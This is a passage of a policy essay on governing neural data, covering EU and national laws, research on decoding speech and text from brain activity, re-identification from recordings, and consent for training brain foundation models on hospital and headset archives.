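The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which gives the European Commission independent advice, thinks this combination of laws is still incomplete. In September 2026 it published a statement on what it calls neuro-AI infrastructures. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* defines these as the whole systems through which companies collect, process and reuse neurodata to build AI applications. They include devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and the business practices around them. The group compares their potential to that of large language models, which both draw on and shape their users' language and preferences.

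It argues that protecting each person's data cannot govern such a system, because the parts together can infer hidden mental states, adapt to the user and influence thinking through continuous feedback. For example, a headband might play sounds to deepen sleep and adjust them every night according to how the wearer's brain responded. She has agreed to the recording and the sounds, and each adjustment uses her data for the purpose she accepted. If after a year she can no longer sleep without the headband, or feels different in the mornings, her rights to see and delete her data will not help her much.

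Yuste and Goering also describe a person who refuses to be recorded but is still exposed by other people's data. She has no brain data to delete, and someone else owns the model trained on everyone else's recordings. Data protection law would give her rights over the conclusions drawn about her, but little say in whether anyone should build the model. The group seems right that something is missing on both counts.

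Its remedies are less distinctive than its diagnosis. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists five:

- define neurodata, and the inferences drawn from them, in EU data protection law and strengthen their protection
- develop brain foundation models and related infrastructures responsibly
- protect people against disproportionate control where others use neurodata or inferences in decisions with serious consequences
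- build public-interest capacity in Europe to govern these systems
- review how well existing EU laws, taken together, deal with neuro-AI

The first proposal is for more data protection, so the group wants to keep that approach and add to it. The third would shift attention from who holds a recording to what decisions people make with it, much as the AI Act's workplace ban does. The fourth reflects concern about Europe's dependence on foreign technology as well as about ethics. The fifth is sensible, given how unsure the firms in the OECD study were about the law, but it is only a proposal to look for gaps. The group, which like UNESCO can only advise, accepts that many of the capabilities it describes are unevenly developed. It says regulation should be proportionate to what exists now and to what may plausibly come.

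### Other national approaches

France has one of the strictest binding rules, and it predates the neurorights debate. Article 16-14 of the Civil Code, which Parliament added in 2011 and tightened in 2021, permits brain imaging only for medical purposes, scientific research and expert evidence in court. The court evidence cannot include functional imaging, which shows brain activity. The person must consent in writing to a stated purpose and can withdraw at any time. Because the article limits the purposes, a company could not scan people's brains to test advertisements even with their consent. It is doubtful whether an EEG headband counts as "imaging". The 2021 reform also lets the government ban equipment that alters brain activity if it suspects a serious danger to health.

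Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, also from 2021, is closer to Yuste's campaign. It says that legislation may regulate neurotechnology to guarantee people's control over their identity, their freedom to make decisions and the confidentiality of data about their brain processes. But the charter is a policy statement and gives nobody a right to sue.

Several Latin American proposals follow Chile in seeking constitutional amendments. In Brazil, the state of Rio Grande do Sul added the protection of mental integrity to its constitution in December 2023. An amendment introduced in the federal Senate that year would add mental integrity and "algorithmic transparency" to the national list of fundamental rights and, as in Chile, leave the details to ordinary legislation. A separate bill from 2022 would put neural data into Brazil's general data protection law, the approach Belisario and colleagues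 would prefer for Chile. The Inter-American Juridical Committee, an advisory body of the Organization of American States, adopted a declaration of principles on neurotechnology and human rights in 2023.

Canada has addressed neural data without a new statute. Its federal privacy commissioner already regarded neural data as a form of biometric information under the country's private-sector privacy law. In February 2026 the commissioner added neural data to the types of information it considers generally sensitive, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Beyond Classification* (2026). A regulator can make such a change in weeks, but a later commissioner could reverse it, and a court might disagree with it.

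China regulates brain-computer interfaces mainly as research and as an industry it wants to build. In February 2024 its science ministry released ethical guidelines that prioritize interfaces that restore lost functions and call for more caution about those that enhance healthy people. The guidelines require ethical review, informed consent and protection of participants' privacy. In 2025 the national health insurance authority created price categories for fitting and removing implants, and seven government bodies issued a plan to develop internationally competitive companies by 2030. China's general privacy law protects patients' brain recordings as sensitive medical or biometric information, not as a separate category of neural data.

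## The dispute over whether neural data should be a separate legal category

Most neural data laws rest on a moral claim and on the factual claim that recordings of the nervous system reveal things about people that no other data can. If the factual claim is true, there is a good case for putting these recordings in their own legal category. But companies could easily get around a law that covers only the recordings if a webcam and a few years of text messages reveal just as much.

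### What decoders have recovered from the brain

In May 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published a decoder that turned fMRI scans into continuous text. Three participants each listened to about 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and the team trained a separate model for each participant to predict how that person's brain would respond to a phrase. To decode a new scan, the system used a language model to generate possible wordings and kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan. According to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds*, participants needed no implant and were not limited to a fixed list of words. The decoder often recovered the gist of a story and sometimes its exact words, but an outside expert told the Science Media Centre that even 16 hours of training did not make it consistently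 accurate.

Tang's team also tested whether the decoder worked on people who did not cooperate. It mostly failed on people whose scans were not in its training data, and trained participants could defeat it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. So nobody could have used it on a stranger or on a suspect who resisted. These are limits of one technique, though, and a decoder that needed less training from each person would weaken the first. The need for an fMRI scanner is a more durable obstacle. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, treats fMRI mainly as a research method rather than a practical way for patients to communicate.

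Implants come much closer to reading words that a person has kept silent. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who had lost intelligible speech through motor neurone disease or a stroke and had electrodes in the motor cortex. They began with seven short words, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. A simple classifier identified one woman's imagined words 72.6% of the time, compared with 97.9% when she tried to say them aloud. They then decoded imagined sentences in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the system got between 14% and 33% of words wrong, depending on the participant. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which only two people tried, it got between 26% and 54% wrong.

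Those participants were imagining sentences on request, so Kunz and colleagues also tested whether the implants picked up inner speech that nobody had asked for. They showed the same woman three arrows and had her reproduce the sequence with a joystick. They could partly decode each arrow from a speech area of her brain, presumably because she was saying something like "up, right, up" to herself. The effect disappeared when they showed her a single arrow, or a drawing of lines to copy, which she could remember without words. When two other participants silently counted coloured shapes, the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as the count went on. But when the researchers asked people to think freely, for example about a favourite film quote, most of the output was gibberish.

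Kunz and colleagues also tested two safeguards. They trained one decoder to treat imagined speech as silence and set another to start only after the user thought of a password. The second system detected whether the woman had used the password with 98.75% accuracy. Both safeguards are valuable for keeping an implant from voicing private thoughts, but they control only the device's output. The raw recording still contains the inner speech, and anyone who obtained it could train a decoder without the safeguards.

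The best decoding of brain activity from outside the skull in 2026 came from Meta. Its researchers asked 35 volunteers to memorize short sentences and type them while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brains, a method called magnetoencephalography (MEG). Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports that their system, Brain2Qwerty, got 29% of characters wrong on average. According to Frontier's *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (2026), the error rate was 18% for the best participant and 47% for the worst. With electroencephalography (EEG), the average error rate was 65%. Because the volunteers were moving their fingers, the experiment doesn't show that a scanner can read what people decide not to type.

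Scores like these need careful checking. In *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) took decoders that identify words people are hearing and replaced the EEG or MEG recordings with random noise. In one test, the decoder picked ten candidates from a list of 50 words, and the right word was among them 63.7% of the time with real recordings and 63.2% with noise. The systems' developers had cut each recording at the exact moment a word began, so neighbouring pieces overlapped more when a word was short. The decoder could therefore learn the length of each word without learning anything from the brain. After Zhang and colleagues removed this and similar clues, decoders did clearly better with real recordings than with noise in only one of three datasets for words, and did not do consistently better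 for sentences.

They did not test fMRI, implants or typing. Brain2Qwerty probably uses information from the brain, because its MEG version did far better than its EEG version, and any clues in the rhythm of the typing should have helped both about equally. But the finding makes the evidence about consumer headsets look weak. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single participant silently read five words. The decoders identified the right word 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The useful signal came from the visual cortex about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, so the decoders may have picked up the brain's response to how the word looked rather than any inner voice.

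### What other data reveal about the mind

In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove collects evidence that ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts about people. Researchers have used Facebook likes to infer people's political party with 85% accuracy and their drug use with 65% accuracy, where random guessing between two groups would be right 50% of the time. Others have inferred mental illness from social media posts, and one overview covers 327 studies of this kind. The retailer Target used shopping records to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins.

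Body sensors can record a person's reactions from moment to moment. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, point out that eye tracking shows what catches someone's attention and heart rate shows how strongly it affects them. They cite studies that used EEG, eye movements or heart rate to predict personality traits, drug use and mental health conditions. If a headset also records what its user is looking at, a company can connect each reaction to its cause.

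Whether brain recordings reveal more than these other sources depends on the device. A consumer EEG headband can estimate attention or relaxation, but so can other sensors, and nothing suggests that it reveals more about someone's beliefs than their messages do. The implant, however, picked up words that a person was rehearsing and had not expressed in any way, which no gaze tracker or shopping record has done. The factual case for treating neural data as exceptional is therefore strong for implants, moderate for hospital scanners and weak for headbands.

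### A category for neural data alone

Suppose a games company sells a virtual reality headset with EEG sensors and eye tracking, and also runs a chat service for players. It wants to know when a customer is feeling low, because it expects her to spend more then. It could estimate her mood from her brainwaves, her gaze or the messages she types.

Defenders of a special category want the law to protect brainwaves themselves. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste (2025), in *Mental privacy*, argue, as Ienca and Andorno did, that neural signals are partly involuntary, and add that nobody knows what future analysts will be able to extract from them. They want governments to act on credible evidence of serious harm before the science is certain, for instance by monitoring headsets after they go on sale or temporarily banning the most controversial ones. *Integrating mental privacy within data protection laws*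 compares neural data to genetic information, as Spain's regulator does, and supports what it calls "neuro-exceptionalism".

The argument from involuntary signals also applies to the player's pupils and heart rate, which she cannot control either. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste want any data that could reveal a person's thoughts to be as inviolable as the thoughts themselves. Applied consistently, this standard would also protect her gaze and messages. Under a law that covers only neural data, a company could remove the EEG sensors and keep estimating her mood from her gaze and messages.

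Szoszkiewicz and Yuste's argument about the future is better. More data may make EEG decoding more accurate, and they cite a project that used 175 hours of recordings to correctly identify almost half of 512 spoken phrases. A recording made today could still exist when better decoders arrive. The same is true of voice recordings and old emails, but people have some idea of what those contain, whereas nobody can look at an EEG trace and judge what it might reveal. Still, they overstate what is already possible when they say that consumer scalp devices can infer "inner language". The evidence from silent reading does not support that, because it came from laboratory equipment and a choice of five words.

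A defender of the separate category could fairly reply that a law can be worthwhile without covering everything. Doctors have to keep medical records confidential even though a supermarket might guess a patient's illness. But neural data statutes in the United States mostly exempt hospitals and federally regulated research, which hold nearly all the recordings from implants and scanners. The special category therefore applies mainly to headbands, where the argument that neural data are exceptional is weakest. Other rules protect patients, and legislators alarmed by the results from implants should look at those rules first.

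### Wider categories

Magee and colleagues would replace the category of neural data with a broader one, "cognitive biometrics", which covers neural data and any other data from biometric devices or body sensors that someone could process to infer a mental state, such as a thought, feeling or intention. Marcello Ienca, a co-author, helped coin the word "neurorights", so the proposal is a significant change of emphasis from within the movement. Companies would need opt-in consent, could collect only the data required for a stated purpose, and would have to keep it secure and let people see, correct and sometimes delete it.

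The games company would then need the player's consent to use her gaze as well as her brainwaves. This would close a gap. When Magee and colleagues read the privacy policies of 17 brands, all the makers of brain interfaces and fitness wearables said they collected such data in at least some circumstances. Among six makers of virtual or augmented reality headsets, only Magic Leap clearly guaranteed that biometric data stayed on the device by default. But the definition would not cover the player's messages, even if she writes in them that she is miserable, because no body sensor produces the text.

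An obvious worry is that the category is too broad. Almost any signal from the body might reveal a mental state to a good enough model, so a step counter could count as a cognitive biometric device. Magee and colleagues answer that laws on biometric identification face similar uncertainty, and that regulators can issue guidance on doubtful cases. That seems workable, though companies would have to keep checking whether new research meant the law now covered an old sensor. Their suggestions for limiting collection are less convincing. They propose that a company might collect only the conclusions drawn from raw data. This would keep a user's eye movements private but give the company an estimate of her mood, which is what she most wants to protect.

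The idea has influential supporters. According to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, Nita Farahany, another of its three proponents, chairs the Uniform Law Commission's study committee on mental privacy and is helping to develop a proposal for state laws. She and Ienca also helped write the first draft of UNESCO's Recommendation. That draft included a version of their definition, so it is not independent support for the definition. In *Beyond neural data*, Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) also argue for protection that does not depend on the technology. Their argument is sound, although Thomas Oxley runs the implant maker Synchron, which would benefit if the law stopped treating brain devices as uniquely dangerous.

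Victory, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, shows why changing the definition of neural data keeps causing problems. The nervous system takes part in nearly everything the body does, so a definition that includes the peripheral nerves could cover the movement of a computer mouse or the messages the player types. Legislators can exclude the physical effects of nerve activity, as Montana did, but this also excludes the size of her pupils, which her headset can measure and which may reveal her mood. Limiting the law to instruments that measure nerve activity, as a court might limit Chile's amendment, would exclude her typing but still leave her pupil data unprotected.

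Solove doubts that any list of sensitive data can work. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), he calls protection for neural data necessary but "far from sufficient", because companies can learn so much about mental life from other data. Even without the player's brainwaves, gaze and messages, the games company could still notice that she had started playing at three in the morning. A law that doesn't cover inferences would leave out what the company could learn from this, but if all data that support a sensitive inference count as sensitive, nearly everything qualifies and companies can hardly comply. Consent doesn't solve the problem either, since the player cannot meaningfully agree to conclusions that neither she nor the company can predict when it collects the data.

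This is a strong criticism of relying on categories alone, but it applies less to inferences that a company draws on purpose. The games company knows it is estimating her mood. Delaware's rule on inferences that reveal something like a mental health condition can deal with that without classifying every login time as sensitive. That rule is also already close to regulating how data is used.

### Rules about use

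José Muñoz, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, contributed to a brief supporting Girardi in the case against Emotiv. In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), he now argues that rules based on use would protect people without halting science. The reasoning appears in an earlier Tech Policy Press article, *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough*, which compares raw brain data to crude oil. Most people can learn nothing from an unprocessed recording, but it becomes valuable and sensitive when someone refines it into information about a person's mental life. *Neuroscience, Mental Privacy, and the Law* similarly argues that in courts and government, the main danger is the misuse and misinterpretation of brain data rather than its collection.

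For the player, such a rule might forbid companies to time their offers by her estimated mood, whether they estimate it from her brainwaves, gaze, messages or playing hours. A company would gain nothing by switching from one kind of data to another. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work takes the same approach, but it covers only biometric data. Such a rule would also help researchers. A laboratory that shares EEG files to study sleep draws no conclusions about any individual, but under a rule based on the source of the data, it may face different duties in each state.

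A rule about use can also address mistakes, which matter a great deal because decoders sometimes do no better with brain recordings than with noise. If a lender refused the player credit because a headset wrongly labelled her depressed, her main complaint would be about the decision, and a right to delete her brainwave data would come too late to help her challenge it. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Brandon Garrett's argument that people need a meaningful chance to challenge automated findings that affect them.

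Rules about use are hard to enforce because outsiders can rarely see how a company uses data. A regulator can buy a headset and check whether it asks for consent before recording, but needs access to internal systems to prove that the company times its offers to users' moods. Legislators also have to think of a harmful use before they can ban it, unless they write the rule so broadly that it becomes vague. And such rules leave the data in storage, where hackers or the police might get them. Girardi's case supports Muñoz only in part. The court objected to a new use without new consent, but Girardi also wanted his recordings erased, and a rule about use would not by itself have required that.

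Limits on collecting and storing data work better when combined with limits on using it. Limits on collection and storage make most sense for recordings that could reveal a great deal and that the person cannot inspect, which suggests starting with implants. Limits on use make most sense where many kinds of data can reveal the same thing, such as a person's mood. Neural data would then not need a single legal status. Implant recordings would get strict protection from the start, while headband recordings would get roughly the same protection as eye-tracking data.

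### When the use is imitation

Suppose the games company went further and built a program that imitated the player, either to test which offers she would accept or to keep her friends chatting when she was offline. With the technology of 2026, the company would start with her messages and voice. A language model can learn her phrasing from text, whereas scalp EEG contains very little information about what she would say. A neural data statute would cover neither her messages nor her voice, and a law on cognitive biometrics might cover only her voice.

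A rule based on how data is used could require a person's specific consent before anyone built a system to speak, choose or react as she would, whatever data went into it. A company that had lawfully collected her messages for a chat service would still need that consent, including if it later added her brainwaves to capture reactions she never put into words. Deleting her name from the files would not remove the requirement as long as the system still imitated her. These protections would be useful well before anyone could copy a brain, since a crude imitation may be good enough to manipulate her or deceive her friends.

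Legislators would then have to define imitation, and they could also define it too broadly or too narrowly. An email program that learns to finish a user's sentences imitates her slightly, and a brain digital twin that doctors use to plan a patient's epilepsy surgery predicts how her brain will react. A sensible rule would allow the first as part of a service the user had chosen and the second with the patient's consent. A model that predicts what similar players will buy is harder to classify, because it might forecast one player's choices quite well without being a model of her in particular. The best available test is probably what the company built the system to do and how it uses the results. That test is easier to apply than one based on whether data comes from the nervous system, though a company could still build a system for one purpose and discover later that it imitates people.

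A ban on unauthorized imitation would depend on everyone who ever holds the data obeying it. If someone breaks the rule using a few years of chat messages, the person imitated can demand that they shut the program down, and the damage may be limited. Storing a recording detailed enough to help reproduce her mind would be far more dangerous, because a single violation could create something that courts might be unable or unwilling to erase. Such recordings would need strict limits on who may make them and how long they may keep them, as well as rules about use.

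## Recordings collected for one purpose and used to train AI

US neural data laws mostly exempt hospital and research archives, such as Temple University Hospital's seizure recordings. These archives became far more valuable once developers learned to train AI models on them without labels.

### Training without labels

Until recently, training an AI system to detect seizures required recordings in which experts had marked each segment as "seizure" or "non-seizure". Marking them was slow and expensive. Hanley and colleagues note that specialists may spend days searching recordings for a few seconds or minutes of relevant activity, and that several of them often have to review the same data before they agree.

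In pretraining, a brain foundation model learns from recordings that nobody has labeled. The developer divides a recording into short patches, hides some of them and has the model predict the hidden patches from the rest. Nobody has to supply the right answers, because the recording contains them. The training software compares the prediction with the real signal, commonly by calculating the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predicted and real voltages at the hidden points. The software adjusts the model slightly to reduce this error, then repeats the process with other patches, many thousands of times. *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), a survey that covers the pretraining of 55 EEG models, finds that most of them learn by recovering input that the developers have hidden or corrupted.

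To predict well, the model has to learn regularities in brain activity, such as how the signals at neighbouring electrodes relate to each other. It may also learn to reproduce blinks and electrical noise, which is wasted effort. *EEG-JEPA* (2026) tries to avoid this by having the model predict a second network's internal summary of the hidden part instead of its exact voltages. With the same data and training time, this raised the average accuracy score across 14 tasks from 40.5% to 50.4%. Another model, *SpecBraM* (2026), predicts how strong the brain's rhythms are in each frequency band. The data have changed less than the methods, and most EEG foundation models still pretrain on the Temple archive.

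The need for labels used to protect patients, although nobody had planned it. Recordings with seizure labels were good for building seizure detectors and not much else, so a patient who agreed to vague "future research" could guess roughly what the research would be about. Hanley and colleagues call this a "structural protection" and argue that foundation models remove it. A developer can now combine recordings from different machines, hospitals and experiments, and wait until after pretraining to decide what the model is for. Companies could always pay experts to label a seizure archive for some other purpose, but the cost discouraged most of them. Fine-tuning a pretrained model may take only a handful of labelled examples.

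### Where the recordings come from

Brain data has no equivalent of the public internet, so developers pool whatever archives they can find. BrainWave was trained on 40,000 hours of recordings, or more than four and a half years of continuous brain activity. BrainLM, a model for fMRI, was trained on 6,700 hours of scans. El Ouahidi and colleagues trained their 2025 EEG model, REVE, on over 60,000 hours of recordings from about 25,000 people, drawn from 92 datasets. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026) relies entirely on a 4.4-terabyte collection of public EEG datasets that an earlier project had already used. A volunteer who took part in one university experiment may therefore have contributed to several models without hearing about any of them.

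Companies combine these public archives with their customers' recordings to train AI models. Hanley and colleagues report that Emotiv, the company Girardi sued in Chile, has trained a foundation model on the Temple archive and its proprietary data. Neurosity, a smaller headset maker, has released a model built from Temple recordings and probably data from its own device. Muse already runs foundation models in its sleep headbands, and the start-up Piramidal is testing one in intensive care at the Cleveland Clinic. Synchron, which makes implants, has announced its own model.

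Some firms would rather sell neural recordings than build models with them. In 2025, brain.space raised $11 million for a business that Hanley and colleagues describe as "Brain-Data-as-a-Service", in which a provider standardizes neural recordings and licenses them to developers. Hanley and colleagues expect a wider market to follow, much like the trade in location and shopping data. So far there are few known deals, and the evidence for such a market is mostly about incentives. Developers have reason to buy recordings because models keep improving with more data, and one EEG model was still improving after 10,000 hours. Developers of other kinds of AI may want recordings too. In one experiment, researchers adjusted a speech model so that its internal states better matched people's fMRI responses, a technique called brain-tuning, and the model then needed less data to learn.

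Recordings can also reach other companies without a bulk sale. According to *BrainPhone* (2026), Emotiv's software passes raw EEG to any outside application with the right licence, and an audit of app stores for brain-computer interfaces found no way for users to control which apps received raw EEG. Someone who installs a meditation game may give its developer the same data the headset maker holds.

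### Consent to an unknown use

Hanley and colleagues describe how a series of defensible steps can lead to a result that few participants would have accepted. A person lets researchers use their EEG in future research with their name removed. A university team trains a diagnostic model on it and releases the model publicly, as scientists often do, so that others can build medical tools. A surveillance firm downloads the model and adapts it to track employees' stress and attention. The participant never agreed to help monitor office workers, but it is hard to say which step broke the agreement.

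Blood samples have been reused in a similar way. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for diabetes research, and researchers later used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. Those samples at least stayed with researchers, whereas anyone can copy a public AI model.

When a developer combines recordings collected under different agreements, it is unclear which agreement governs the resulting model. A single model may be trained on hospital records, university experiments supervised by an ethics board, and recordings from headbands whose users accepted the terms of service. An epilepsy patient may have agreed only to medical research, while the headband's terms allowed almost any use.

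Hanley and colleagues propose different safeguards for new and old recordings. They recommend that anyone collecting brain data that might train a foundation model say so explicitly, and mention that later uses may be commercial and unrelated to medicine. Developers who use older datasets should check the original terms. If nobody had considered this kind of training, developers should avoid the data unless they have further authorization or a "robust justification". When developers mix datasets, they should follow the strictest terms for the time being. They should also test whether outsiders could extract personal data from the model, and allow only controlled access if they are unsure.

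The strictest-terms rule would have the most effect. If one archive in a pool of 90 prohibited commercial use, nobody could sell the resulting model, so companies would have good reason to leave that archive out. Its contributors would then get what they had agreed to. But developers can follow the rule only if they know the terms, and old archives are often poorly documented. The exception for a robust justification offers less protection, because the developer who wants the data would also decide whether the justification is robust. All the safeguards are voluntary.

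Explicit disclosure has a more basic limit. People can be warned that a model may have uses nobody can yet name, but in consenting they accept a risk rather than agree to a purpose. Hanley and colleagues themselves doubt whether such consent can be "informed". They favour adding collective oversight, such as committees that review requests for data on behalf of all the contributors. They are wary of paying people for recordings, because this could pressure poor people to sell something they would otherwise keep private. Committees seem better than longer forms because they can review the surveillance firm's request when it arrives, though only while access to the model or the data remains controlled.

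### Recognizing people from brain recordings

Much of this data escapes privacy law because it no longer includes names. Whether removing names is enough depends partly on how easily someone can trace a recording back to a person.

*Functional connectome fingerprinting* (Finn, Shen and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers used fMRI scans of 126 people to build a connectivity profile for each person, measuring how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rose and fell together. They then took a profile from a second day and looked for the most similar one from the first. When people had rested in the scanner on both days, the best match was the right person about 93% to 94% of the time. When at least one scan was taken during a task, the figure fell to between 54% and 87%.

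In *Brief segments of neurophysiological activity enable individual differentiation* (2021), da Silva Castanheira and colleagues used MEG recordings to tell 158 people apart about as well as the fMRI studies had. They needed as little as 30 seconds of data and could still match people to recordings made weeks later. The strength of each person's brain rhythms worked as well as connectivity profiles. EEG picks up the same rhythms, so the result is relevant to headbands. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) matched people across sessions in two public EEG datasets and tested a filter meant to prevent this. The filter disguised one mathematical summary of the signal, but attackers who analysed the signal in other ways could still identify many participants.

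An unnamed EEG is distinctive, but a thief can't tell whose it is without also having a recording of the same person with a name attached. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that someone who steals a neural dataset can re-identify people without names or other details because the signals carry their identity. In all these experiments, the researchers had a second recording of the same person to compare with the first.

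Ordinary structural MRI scans are an exception, because they show the face. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, cite a test in which software reconstructed the faces of 182 people from their scans and compared them with photographs. Free software ranked the right person first in up to 59% of cases, and commercial systems did so in 92% to 98%. Removing the face from the scan greatly lowers the success rate. In another study, it was 9.6% with 157 possible matches, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000. Laboratory results from a hundred or so people can therefore make an attack look much more practical than it would be against a whole population, although the success rate for EEG matching may not fall as quickly.

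Pernet and colleagues asked brain imaging experts to rate 34 types of data. They classed only one, unaltered structural MRI and CT scans, as identifiable. Another 20 types, including raw EEG, were "distinctive", meaning they can single out an individual but do not readily lead to a name. The other 13 were rated unlikely to do either. Pernet and colleagues conclude that, as far as identification is concerned, between 38% and 67% of the types could be shared with minimal restrictions. The lower figure counts only those 13 types, and the higher one adds ten borderline distinctive types.

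Raw EEG is one of the borderline types, which is hard to justify. On a five-point scale for singling people out, the experts gave it a 3 but gave the EEG power spectrum a 4. The power spectrum measures the strength of each rhythm, and standard software can calculate it from the raw recording, so the raw recording must be at least as distinctive. The ratings are also judgments rather than measurements, and only four people joined the group discussion that covered EEG. Most of the experts work in a field that depends on sharing data. Still, the group included da Silva Castanheira, and its central point, that a recording can be unique without being traceable, is sound.

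The conclusion depends on few collections of brain recordings having names attached. Pernet and colleagues are right that no public database of "brain-prints" exists, but every headband company with user accounts is building a private one. Such a company could look for matches between its customers' recordings and those in a hospital archive without names. As companies sell more headbands, people in the old archives become less protected, even though the archives haven't changed.

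### What counts as de-identified

American hospitals can remove patient information from HIPAA's protection in two ways. They can delete a fixed list of identifiers, provided they do not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone, or they can get an expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small. As Hanley and colleagues explain, once a hospital has released a dataset this way, the rules under which it collected the data no longer apply. The first method works less well for EEGs than for spreadsheets, because the distinctive part of an EEG remains after the hospital has deleted everything on the list. With the second method, the expert can consider whether someone has other recordings, labeled with names, to compare the EEG with.

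The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, proposed a more demanding test in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published in draft in July 2026. Under the draft, data are anonymous if they contain no record unique to one person, no one can link them to other data about the same person, and no one can infer anything specific and meaningful about that person from them. If any of these conditions isn't met, the holder has to examine whether someone could distinguish the person from others and treat them differently, using means that someone is reasonably likely to use. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment on the draft until 30 October.

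A long EEG recording would almost certainly fail the first question. The rest of the analysis depends on who holds it. A developer with secure servers and no other brain data could reasonably argue that the recording is anonymous in its hands, but one that also sells headbands would find this harder because it might match the recording to a customer. A contract that forbids matching would help but would not be conclusive, since the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equal to a legal one. A company also should not rely on having no motive to identify anyone.

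This creates a problem for open science. A laboratory that publishes EEG files online has to consider what every headband company could do with them, since any of those companies can download them. The same files might be anonymous in a locked archive but personal data on a public website. The EDPB also warns that identification gets easier over time and recommends periodic reassessment, but a laboratory cannot recall files that other people have already downloaded.

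### Licensing the headband user's recordings

Suppose the woman with the EEG headband agreed to let the company score her sleep and stress. A year later, the company licenses her recordings and those of its other customers to a developer training a foundation model. If her name or account number is still attached, the laws of Colorado, California, Montana and the EU differ on whether the company must ask her again.

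In Colorado, her recordings are probably not sensitive data, because neither company uses them to identify her. She can still opt out of their sale, which should include a paid licence to the developer. Colorado's general privacy law also requires consent for a new purpose that is neither necessary for nor compatible with the company's original stated purposes. Training another firm's AI has little to do with scoring her sleep, so the company should ask her again unless it listed such training from the start. These rules apply only if the company is large enough to be covered by the law.

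California also lets her opt out of a sale, and requires consent for new uses that customers would not reasonably expect. It is less clear whether she gets the extra protection for neural data, because the developer could say that its model only predicts missing voltages and infers nothing about her. But the headband company collected the recordings partly to infer her stress, so she has a good argument that her right to limit their use already covers them. She would have to exercise that right before the company sends the files.

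Montana's rule is the strictest as written. Its genetic privacy law requires separate express consent before a company discloses neural data to another firm or uses them beyond the product's main purpose. Licensing the data to an AI developer would involve both disclosure and a new use. However, the law's old definition of an "entity" probably doesn't cover the headband company.

Under EU law, the company needs a legal ground for the licence. Sleep recordings are very probably health data, so it would normally need her explicit consent unless it can rely on an exception such as scientific research. The EDPB (2026) adopted draft guidelines on scientific research in April. Its factsheet, *Scientific research* (2026), explains that the law presumes research to be compatible with the original purpose of collection, even if that purpose had nothing to do with research. The company would still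 need a legal ground and safeguards. The researchers could refuse a later request to erase her data if erasure would seriously impair the project.

The developer would therefore want to call its training scientific research. The EDPB looks at six factors, including whether the work is methodical, ethical, verifiable and independent, and whether it aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing. Commercial funding alone does not disqualify the work. Hogan Lovells notes that a drug company's clinical trial can qualify, but a retailer's analysis of its sales cannot. A developer that studied sleep disorders and published its methods would have a good case, unlike one that trained a secret model to sell to advertisers.

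A general-purpose model is hard to classify because its developer may not know what it will be for. The draft guidelines accept "broad consent" to a certain area of research when the exact projects are still unknown, but Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board releases new guidelines* says that each project must stay within that area and within people's reasonable expectations. Baker Botts' *EDPB issues draft guidelines for use of personal data for scientific research* adds that nobody may store personal data for entirely unspecified "scientific research purposes". Sleep medicine would be specific enough, but "training foundation models" probably would not be, because it is a technique rather than an area of research.

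The company could try to avoid these rules by removing her name first. This would work in Colorado and California if the recordings passed a test much like Vermont's, but raw EEG might fail it. If the recordings passed, the company would not have to ask her, and she could not opt out.

Removing the name achieves less in the EU. Anonymising personal data is itself a use of the data, so it needs a legal ground, and health data also need an exception. The EDPB presumes that the original ground covers anonymisation only if the company does it as part of the same activity and for the same purpose. Preparing files for an AI developer is a different purpose. The company must also tell customers, when it collects their data, who will receive the data, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. Chile's Supreme Court similarly held in Girardi's case that anonymising recordings does not replace consent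 to use them in research.

In the United States, the exemptions for clinical and research data leave hospital patients and research volunteers with less protection than the headband user. If the developer combined her recordings with the Temple archive, she might be able to object, but the patients could not.

### The researchers' case against tighter limits

Neuroscientists have good reasons to fear stricter rules. Pernet and colleagues cite an analysis of one data-sharing project whose recordings led to 913 publications. Collecting the data again for each study would have cost between $0.89 billion and $1.71 billion. Shared data also let other scientists check results, which matters because decoders have sometimes done no better with brain recordings than with noise. Brain foundation models could speed up diagnosis in clinics with few specialists, but they need large, varied archives to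 work well. One EEG system for detecting Parkinson's disease was right for 81% of men but only 64% of women, a gap that more representative data might narrow.

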